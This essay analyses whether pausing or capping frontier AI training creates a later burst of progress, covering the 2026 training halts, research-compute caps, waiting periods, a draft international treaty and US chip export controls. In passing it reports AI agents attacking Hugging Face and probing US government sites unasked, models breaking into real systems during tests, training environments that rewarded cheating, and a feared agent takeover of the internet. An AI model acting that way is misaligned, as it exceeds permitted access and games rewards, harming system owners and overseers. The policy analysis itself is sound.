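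People who share many concerns about AI disagree about *when* to pause it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He thinks trying to learn about dangerous AI from them was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do all these things, so researchers can learn much more from them about how AI goes wrong. He believes that even an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger.

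Amodei gives two reasons for urgency. First, since about the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing much faster because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Second, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a persistent network of hijacked computers.

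If he is right, the top row of the first table applies, and a pause gains more time with useful models than it loses afterwards. His argument also weakens Belrose's concern that a pause would confine alignment research to models too weak to teach researchers much. That was a serious drawback in 2023, but researchers limited to the models of late 2026 would still have plenty to study.

Amodei, though, proposes pacing AI development rather than halting it. Developers would continue to train models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check their work. His first step is to place these evaluators inside AI companies, which Anthropic has committed to do. The next two are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. Progress would still seem fast under this plan, so less unused capacity should build up than under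 a complete pause of the same length.

Waiting to pause until models are useful to study creates its own risk. If a pause starts when AI can already do nearly all the work of AI research, a small gain in efficiency might be enough to automate the rest with the compute the rules still allow. The burst of progress could then come during the pause rather than after it. This danger is greatest if governments act only after AI has put many people out of work, since by then the systems may be close to improving themselves. It is a good reason to restrict some research as well as training. Continuing at full speed would not avoid the danger, because the same systems would arrive even sooner without a pause.

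### What the training halts of 2026 show

Two leading developers stopped some of their training in 2026, but neither stopped everything, so this is an imperfect test of what happens after a pause. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI interrupted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety work.

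After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic paused only the riskier part of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on simulated tasks called environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), most of the training had resumed by 31 August, though staff still had to review some high-risk environments.

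OpenAI's second halt began on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models by 23 October, with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

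The table shows how much the largest training runs would have grown during each halt at the recent rate of fivefold a year. The calculation for Anthropic uses four to six weeks for "several weeks".

| Halt | What stopped | Length | Ordinary growth over that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for release | Two weeks | 6% |
| Anthropic, summer | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks | 13–20% |
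| OpenAI, autumn | Training of the latest models | Up to four weeks | 13% |

These amounts are far too small to produce a visible burst. Even if OpenAI had stored all the growth it missed in both halts, its next run would have been only about 20% larger, too little to stand out from the ordinary differences between successive models. The chips were probably not idle either, since OpenAI continued other training in the summer and both companies still had customers to serve.

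A model released soon after a pause may have been trained before it, so release dates can mislead about how much progress the pause stored up. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing its first halt. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. But OpenAI had decided on 7 August, before it announced the halt, that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, so a capable version already existed by then. Anthropic also released a new model, Fable 5.1, around the time it disclosed its halt. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the announcement, says the company had almost certainly finished training that model some time before.

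The halts give some evidence about what developers do during a pause. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research computers and extended its monitoring, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. At the recent growth rate of the world's chips, making up for that takes more than two months. A developer that keeps such safeguards after a pause cannot return to its earlier trend as quickly as one that drops them.

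In April of the same year, by contrast, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month so that staff could repair them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including some that rewarded models for cheating, and brought these environments back only after fixing them. Such repairs may also speed up later training, because less of it is spent on broken tasks. Some of the progress after a pause could therefore come from improvements made during it, and a forecaster who saw only the faster progress would count this as an overhang.

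A company that pauses alone also faces pressures that an industry-wide pause would remove. Its competitors keep improving their models, so it has a strong reason to catch up and can copy methods they have shown to work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports former OpenAI employee Steven Adler's view that ad hoc decisions to slow down are not enough and that the industry needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify. If every developer followed the same rules, none would need to hurry to recover a lost position, though all might still race once the rules ended.

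A better test would need a longer pause, and developers would have to publish the compute used for each large training run and the resulting model's performance for perhaps a year before and after. A return to the earlier trend would support the catch-up model, while a lasting delay equal to the length of the pause would support the other model. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a six-month pause would leave a gap of about 2.2 times, which such records could reveal. A four-week pause would leave a gap of 13%, so little overhang would build up even over a long series of them if developers caught up after each one before the next began.

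## Designing compute limits that do not store up a jump

A halt of a few weeks stores up too little unused capacity to matter, but many proposals would restrict AI development for a year or more. How much builds up in that time depends on the design of the limit. According to AI Impacts, a limit on training compute can cause rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly and progress is able to catch up. Designers can therefore try to keep the unused capacity small, prevent its sudden release, or both.

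| Kind of limit | What it slows | What can build up |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties above a certain training size | Very little | Very little |
| Fixed cap on training runs, or a delay before each one | The largest runs | Chips, algorithms and data |
| Cap on the share of compute used for research | Training, experiments and AI research agents | Chips, which serve customers in the meantime |
| Waiting period before a new model may do research | The use of AI to improve AI | Trained models |
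| Ban on large runs and on research into better methods | Training and algorithms | Chips, if factories keep making them |
| Limit on chip production | Hardware | Algorithms and data |

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) uses "software overhang" for the better methods that researchers keep finding when developers postpone training runs but not research. These unused methods could also spread to competitors before the next run.

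A training cap would also slow some of this research, since experiments need compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 inventions used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimated the compute needed to develop each, and tested caps against the list. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such inventions much. But among inventions that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, so a fixed cap would hinder more of them over time.

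### Training-size thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Their developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

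Neither law limits how large a model a developer can train. A developer that crosses the compute threshold only takes on paperwork and tests, so these laws create almost no overhang. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article, defends thresholds for this limited purpose, as one of the best available ways to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny.

The EU and California thresholds are now far below the frontier. By extrapolation, the largest training run of late 2026 uses 5×10^27 FLOP, which is 500 times the EU threshold and 50 times California's. If that run cost $3 billion, a developer could reach the EU threshold for about $6 million and California's for about $60 million at the same cost per FLOP. Epoch AI projected that between 10 and 80 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of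 new models above any fixed threshold will rise faster every year. A threshold that moved with the frontier, set at a tenth of the largest run's compute, would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028.

Better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold a less useful guide to what a model can do. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in late 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, would take about 4×10^23 FLOP in late 2026. By Epoch AI's faster estimate of tenfold a year, it would take 10^22.

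Inference-time compute has a similar effect. By MIRI's exchange rate, a model trained with a tenth of the compute set by the EU's threshold could match a model trained with exactly that amount on some tests by using about 14 times as many tokens. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that training a model to reason often improves it more per unit of compute than other late-stage training. Developers also spend compute on related work, such as training models to grade another model's answers.

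A hard cap at either figure would have the same weaknesses, because models would go on improving underneath it.

### Caps on research compute

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, proposes in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. Developers would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work, so a developer that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with every competitor. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, in case much of that work improves capabilities anyway, and raising it to 25% once the publication rules work.

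The August essay also describes a stopgap in which customers get 100% of the compute. That amounts to a pause, though developers could still generate training data for later use, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. To keep data from accumulating under the milder rule, the group proposes that developers agree not to train on customers' data or buy text generated by other companies' AI systems.

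In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a single cap on capabilities research for the same group. It defines this research broadly, as training, experiments, producing training data and the AI agents that help with any of these. The table gives the paper's example of a company before and after a cut to 20%. The research share includes customer use that feeds back into training.

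| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very fast progress once AI takes over AI research, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable system.

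To show it is keeping to the cap, a company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals. In the full version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor, that describes about 30 randomly chosen projects the company had not classed as capabilities research.

A rough calculation gives a delay of similar length. If a company cuts research from 66% to 15% of its compute, its research compute falls by a factor of 4.4. If its fleet keeps growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, research compute returns to its old level after about 13 months and continues to grow at the usual pace.

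A cap on the share of compute used for research stores up a smaller jump than a long freeze on run size, but the jump is easy to release. Suppose a law freezes the largest training run at its current size while a developer's fleet grows fourfold a year. After three years, the developer would have enough compute for a run 64 times larger than the law allows. Under the 15% cap, lifting the limit multiplies research compute by 4.4, whether the cap has lasted one year or five. That equals about 13 months of ordinary growth, and the developer could make the jump within weeks by taking chips back from customers.

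The August essay acknowledges another weakness of a constant share, which is that most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group most wants to slow the later stages, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research. As one alternative, the essay considers a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month as judged by outside assessors. Developers would then have to slow down only when moving quickly was unsafe. But nobody yet knows how to measure that risk reliably, and a government could use the assessments against a company it disliked.

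### Waiting periods

A waiting period lets a developer train a new model but delays its use in AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes such a "speed limit" one of five principles for legislation, but still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. It suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models, and a government agency could extend that wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version as an experiment.

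In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested two waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Gould and Bostock assumed that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

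A simplified calculation shows how these assumptions lead to a delay of a few months. Suppose each new model makes research s times as fast as the previous model did, and developers must wait w days before using it. During the wait, research continues at the old speed instead of stopping. As long as the next model takes longer than w days to develop, the time lost is:

delay per generation = w × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

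If each model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait delays research by 30 days per generation, or 120 days over four generations. If each model speeds up research by only 20%, the delay is 10 days per generation. The total delay therefore depends on how many generations remain and how much each one speeds up research, and nobody knows either.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar results from the AI Futures Project's modelling. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait delays them by two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty. The results for the longer wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model,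 which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

The same modelling suggests that delaying training does little by itself to delay dangerous capabilities. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. He called this a substantial sacrifice in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because research continues during the six weeks and Anthropic recovers nearly all the lost time. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic may still have gained what it wanted, since six weeks of security work is useful even if progress catches up afterwards.

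Critics think the 14-day commitment is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude will go through six more generations between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but if each model doubles the speed of research, the formula gives a delay of only 42 days.

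Waiting periods store up trained models, but not many. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it grows about 30% in 60 days, so a model that has waited 60 days is only modestly ahead of the one it replaces. But if AI progressed ten times as fast, a 60-day wait would hold back as much improvement as 20 months bring now. The August essay's stricter version, which allows only models at least nine months old to help with AI research, would hold back more however fast progress is.

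The details of the rule also affect what accumulates. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period that starts when a developer registers a particular version of a model with an auditor. The period would initially last 10 days and could rise to 90. During it, the developer could keep training that version but could use it only for safety testing. annawang decided against also blocking training, because that would cause unused algorithms to build up and discourage developers from submitting versions for testing.

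In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (LessWrong, 2026), elifland and romeo judge research caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when new models contribute more to research.

### MIRI's draft agreement

National limits are likely to be brief. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, so the United States could not slow down alone for much longer than that. International limits could last for decades, which would give chips and algorithms far more time to accumulate.

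*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted for MIRI, proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute DeepSeek used for V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and could use only methods on an approved list. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

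Existing chips would stay in use. Governments would find them and bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, where the chips could keep running today's models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at a third of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, would need six years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Factories could keep making chips, and the coalition would track the new ones from production to ensure they were monitored too.

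Research on more capable general-purpose AI would stop. Scher and colleagues regret this restriction but consider it necessary, because a limit on compute alone would gradually become less effective. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to approve the training. A single invention can also suddenly reduce the compute needed. They cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress. A new approach to AI might need far less hardware than current models do.

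Of the limits compared here, this combination does the most to stop algorithms from accumulating, but hardware could still accumulate. If chip sales stayed at their 2026 level for ten years and no chips wore out, the world's stock would grow about sevenfold. Anyone who broke away from the agreement would then have those chips but few new methods. Scher and colleagues considered the objection that a country could use existing chips to build superintelligence quickly after leaving. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips, however, to preserve the benefits of current AI and make the agreement easier to accept, and would rely on monitoring and enforcement to deal with the danger.

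The draft agreement has no fixed end date. Possible conditions for lifting the limits include a years-long record of solved alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. If governments kept to these conditions, there would be no sudden race when the limits ended. The agreement could still collapse early, and the chips would then be available at once.

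### Design choices and their costs

Limiting chip production is the most direct way to keep hardware from accumulating, whereas export rules mainly change who can buy chips. Holding sales at their 2026 level for two years would leave the world with about a third of the chips that the recent trend implies. A production limit might also slow research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model in which better methods come from experiments that need compute. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. The model assumes that AI cannot keep speeding up its own improvement without more hardware, which is one of the main points in dispute.

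A limit on chip production would raise costs for everyone who uses AI, since the same chips train models and serve customers, and the market is already short of them. It would not limit the use of chips that sellers have already delivered. It would also be slow to reverse because new factories take years to build, which is an advantage for someone worried about a sudden jump.

Lifting a limit in steps prevents a sudden jump only if the steps are the right size. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends caps that rise over time, or taxes at a variable rate, partly because nobody knows in advance when a pause would be most useful. As in the catch-up calculation for a pause, the stock of unused capacity shrinks only if the cap grows faster than developers' capacity.

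Suppose developers could afford runs 16 times larger than the cap, and their capacity grows fourfold a year. If the cap rises eightfold a year, the gap halves every year and closes after four. During those years, the largest runs grow one and a half times as fast as usual, measured in orders of magnitude. If the cap rises only threefold a year, the gap instead grows by a third every year, so raising the cap too slowly makes a later collapse of the cap more dangerous. Gradual lifting also works only if the authority behind the cap survives until the end, while companies press for larger steps throughout.

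Redirecting compute to customers makes a limit cheaper for developers and therefore easier to enact. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company serves customers with 2.7 times as much compute as before, and its revenue could rise by the same factor if prices held. But the company could spend that money on more chips. The AI Futures Project calls compute held back from research under an international deal "dry tinder", because it could enable a very fast takeoff if the deal broke down. In an earlier scenario, the group proposed addressing this risk through "mutually assured compute destruction", which, as its name suggests, would leave neither side with the chips to race.

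Redirecting compute to safety research brings in no revenue, but it produces knowledge that remains useful after the limit ends. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to compare taking that compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay new capabilities, so there is no held-back progress to release later. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. In the main version of the model, a large early shift from customers to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers it by at most one more percentage point. That result depends heavily on how much safety researchers can learn from extra compute, which nobody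 has measured well.

Regulators can also adjust limits as algorithms improve. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure what the best models can do, including unreleased ones, and change the compute shares if progress is too fast. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. But frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan, and measured capabilities depend on how well testers get a model to perform.

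A limit defined by training compute would have to fall quickly to keep covering models of the same ability. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 in a little over four years. If the price of computing also keeps falling by a factor of 1.5 each year, a 10^24 FLOP training run would then cost about $110,000. Regulators would have to supervise university departments and small companies as well as a few large developers, unless they also slowed the research that makes training cheaper.

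## Whether export controls store up progress for later

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls act like a compute cap on one country's developers while their competitors keep growing. After DeepSeek's success, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (January 2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers were learning to do more with limited computing power.

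The overhang claim is that if Chinese developers later got plenty of chips, their progress could leap, because the methods they had learned under scarcity would multiply the effect of the new hardware. They might get the chips because American policy changed, Chinese factories caught up or data centers abroad rented them out. For the leap to happen, scarcity must have produced methods that developers with ample chips lack, those methods must still work on far more hardware, and the hardware must arrive quickly.

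### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

According to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, the 2022 rule banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the limits, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. The government tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In December 2025 President Trump partly reversed the policy by announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The following month BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, began reviewing export applications for such chips case by case.

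Chinese companies could also use newer chips without importing them, by renting time in data centers in other countries. BIS (2026) restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provide such power have 90 days to get a licence.

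Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. Running at a third of their rated speed, 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about 11 weeks. The same chips would take more than 300 years to complete a run of 5×10^27 FLOP, the likely size of the largest training run in late 2026.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

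Scarcity does seem to influence what Chinese developers work on. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) interprets their compute-efficient models and software as an adjustment to the controls. A recent example is GLM-5.4, which the developer Z.AI released on 23 November while a much larger model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two trillion to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is good evidence that a developer short of chips can find large efficiency gains, but a developer with plenty of chips would want the same gains.

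According to an article in The Wire China, American companies also constantly optimise their models to fit fixed budgets, and startups with few chips would lead the field if shortages produced better ideas. Mertens and colleagues' efficiency data support the article's argument, since Microsoft's models got far more from their compute than DeepSeek's did.

DeepSeek was not especially short of chips when it developed its methods, either. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes that the company ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, and that its efficiency gains may stem from this earlier access to chips. However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint.

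Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, is an even weaker example of a company succeeding because chips were scarce. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, among Nvidia's newest chips, and had used more of them in Thailand, probably for training. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Cornelißen cites separate reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for K3.

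Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. Savings from distillation probably don't count as stored progress, because getting more chips doesn't give a developer a stronger model to learn from.

### Whether the gains multiply with more hardware

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates compute-dependent improvements, which help mostly in large training runs, from compute-independent ones, which save compute at every scale. A developer with few chips can find and use compute-independent improvements, and would keep the savings after getting more chips.

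In theory, compute-dependent methods offer the best support for the overhang claim. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that such methods imply a multiplier that grows with total compute, so a developer that had collected several could gain more than the increase in chips alone would suggest. But Gundlach and colleagues infer that a developer that cannot do large runs would struggle to discover these methods.

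A developer short of chips could instead copy methods that richer competitors have already tested. When the chips arrived, it would catch up with those competitors, which would change the world much less than leaping past them. Methods also spread in the other direction. DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download their models, so American developers can study the designs and adopt what works.

Other savings would shrink on better hardware. Software that works around slow connections between chips, for example, helps little once the connections are fast.

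### A fivefold rise in one year

Suppose a Chinese developer's computing power normally doubles every year, then rises fivefold in one year, from 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. The new total is still less than half of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Suppose also that the developer, because it was short of chips, has learned to get three times as much from each one as its American competitors do.

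Methods that everyone shares improve threefold a year, so the Chinese developer's effective compute normally grows sixfold a year. If the leading American developer's computing power grows fourfold, as OpenAI's did in 2025, its effective compute grows 12-fold. The table shows three possible results of the sudden rise, depending on what happens to the threefold advantage.

| Kind of method | Advantage per chip, before and after | Growth in effective compute | Speed compared with a normal year | Change in its lag behind the leader |
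|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the same share at any scale | 3, then 3 | 15-fold | 1.5 times | 1 month shorter |
| Saves more at larger scale | 3, then 6 | 30-fold | 1.9 times | 4 months shorter |
| Works around poor chips | 3, then 1.5 | 7.5-fold | 1.1 times | 2 months longer |

A fivefold increase in chips is only slightly more than the leader's ordinary growth, so it does little to close the gap by itself. The developer gains several months only if its methods become twice as valuable at the larger scale and the leader fails to copy them. Even then, it progresses only about twice as fast as usual. A larger or faster increase would have a stronger effect, so the claim also depends on how quickly the chips could arrive.

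### How quickly new chips could arrive

The decision to allow H200 sales to China is the clearest case of loosened controls, but very few sales followed. In February 2026, two months after the announcement, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

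By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. None of the chips had arrived, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, because the Chinese government had told companies to pause their orders while it looked for ways to depend less on American chips. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 after eight months of licences.

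An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so ten full orders would have added 750,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million. The full orders would have increased that total by 27%, while the chips ByteDance and Tencent received add less than 1%. A sudden release therefore requires the Chinese government's cooperation as well as an American licence.

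Chinese factories are unlikely to supply a surge in computing power. CNAS, a Washington think tank, averaged several estimates of Huawei's 2026 output and got about 390,000 H200-equivalents. That would add 14% to China's total in a year when the world's stock grows about 2.6-fold. Huawei does not plan to release a chip close to the H200 until the end of 2027.

Some critics say the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry faster. But according to an Asia Society essay, the Chinese government has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, and the controls mainly forced companies to use inferior substitutes. Either way, chip factories take years to expand, so growth in China's domestic chip production would probably be gradual rather than sudden.

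Renting abroad is much faster because the chips are already installed and running. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could have been renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents from cloud providers. If the November rule cuts off this supply and the government later lifts the rule, developers could in principle have chips again within weeks. But Asian data centers have begun to approach American customers to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times, and contracts with these new customers would delay any return.

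China could also release an overhang by concentrating the chips it already has, which would not require any change in American policy. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough computing power in one leading developer. If the government gave all 2.8 million H100-equivalents to a single company, that company would have more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But these chips are of many types and have many owners, and some may be outside China.

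### Evidence that controls mainly slow progress

The opposing view is that a chip shortage holds a developer back more by limiting its experiments than it helps by making the developer more efficient. Barnett notes that some inventions take few calculations in total but still need a lot of hardware at once, so a developer can't always make up for a small cluster by waiting longer. A shortage also hurts the business that pays for research. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. If Moonshot got more chips, it would therefore use some of them to serve waiting customers before expanding its training runs.

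RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares computing power to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many. This would explain how China can produce competitive models while export controls hold back its AI industry as a whole.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary with the test. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

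Raschka (2026) found smaller gaps in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. At release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it in November and 93 days behind by 3 December. American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

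The shrinking gap is some evidence that Chinese developers have found ways around the shortage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market in chips. The more developers get around the controls, the less progress is stored for later, because they are already using the chips and the better algorithms together.

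K3 offers a rough test of this. If the reports about its training are right, Moonshot combined methods it developed when chips were scarce with some of the best chips available. K3 was still about three months behind the best public model. If Moonshot had built up a large store of superior methods, K3 should have been ahead. Nobody outside the company knows how many of these chips it used, though, and distillation may have contributed to the result.

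Moonshot's plans suggest that it doesn't expect efficiency to replace chips. For Kimi K4, it reportedly wanted a significantly larger model and more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). According to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times, losing all its overseas computing power could double the time between Moonshot's major models, from six months to a year or more. Cornelißen calculates that, in that case, K4 would arrive in mid-2027.

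These are anonymous forecasts about a rule only two weeks old. American companies have also tightened their safeguards against distillation, which contributed to Z.AI's delay, so any slowdown in 2027 will have more than one cause. The best evidence would come if Moonshot lost access for a year and then regained it. A return to one major model every six months would mean the rule had only delayed its work. If Moonshot instead released several much better models in quick succession and overtook American developers that had kept their chips throughout, it would have stored up progress.
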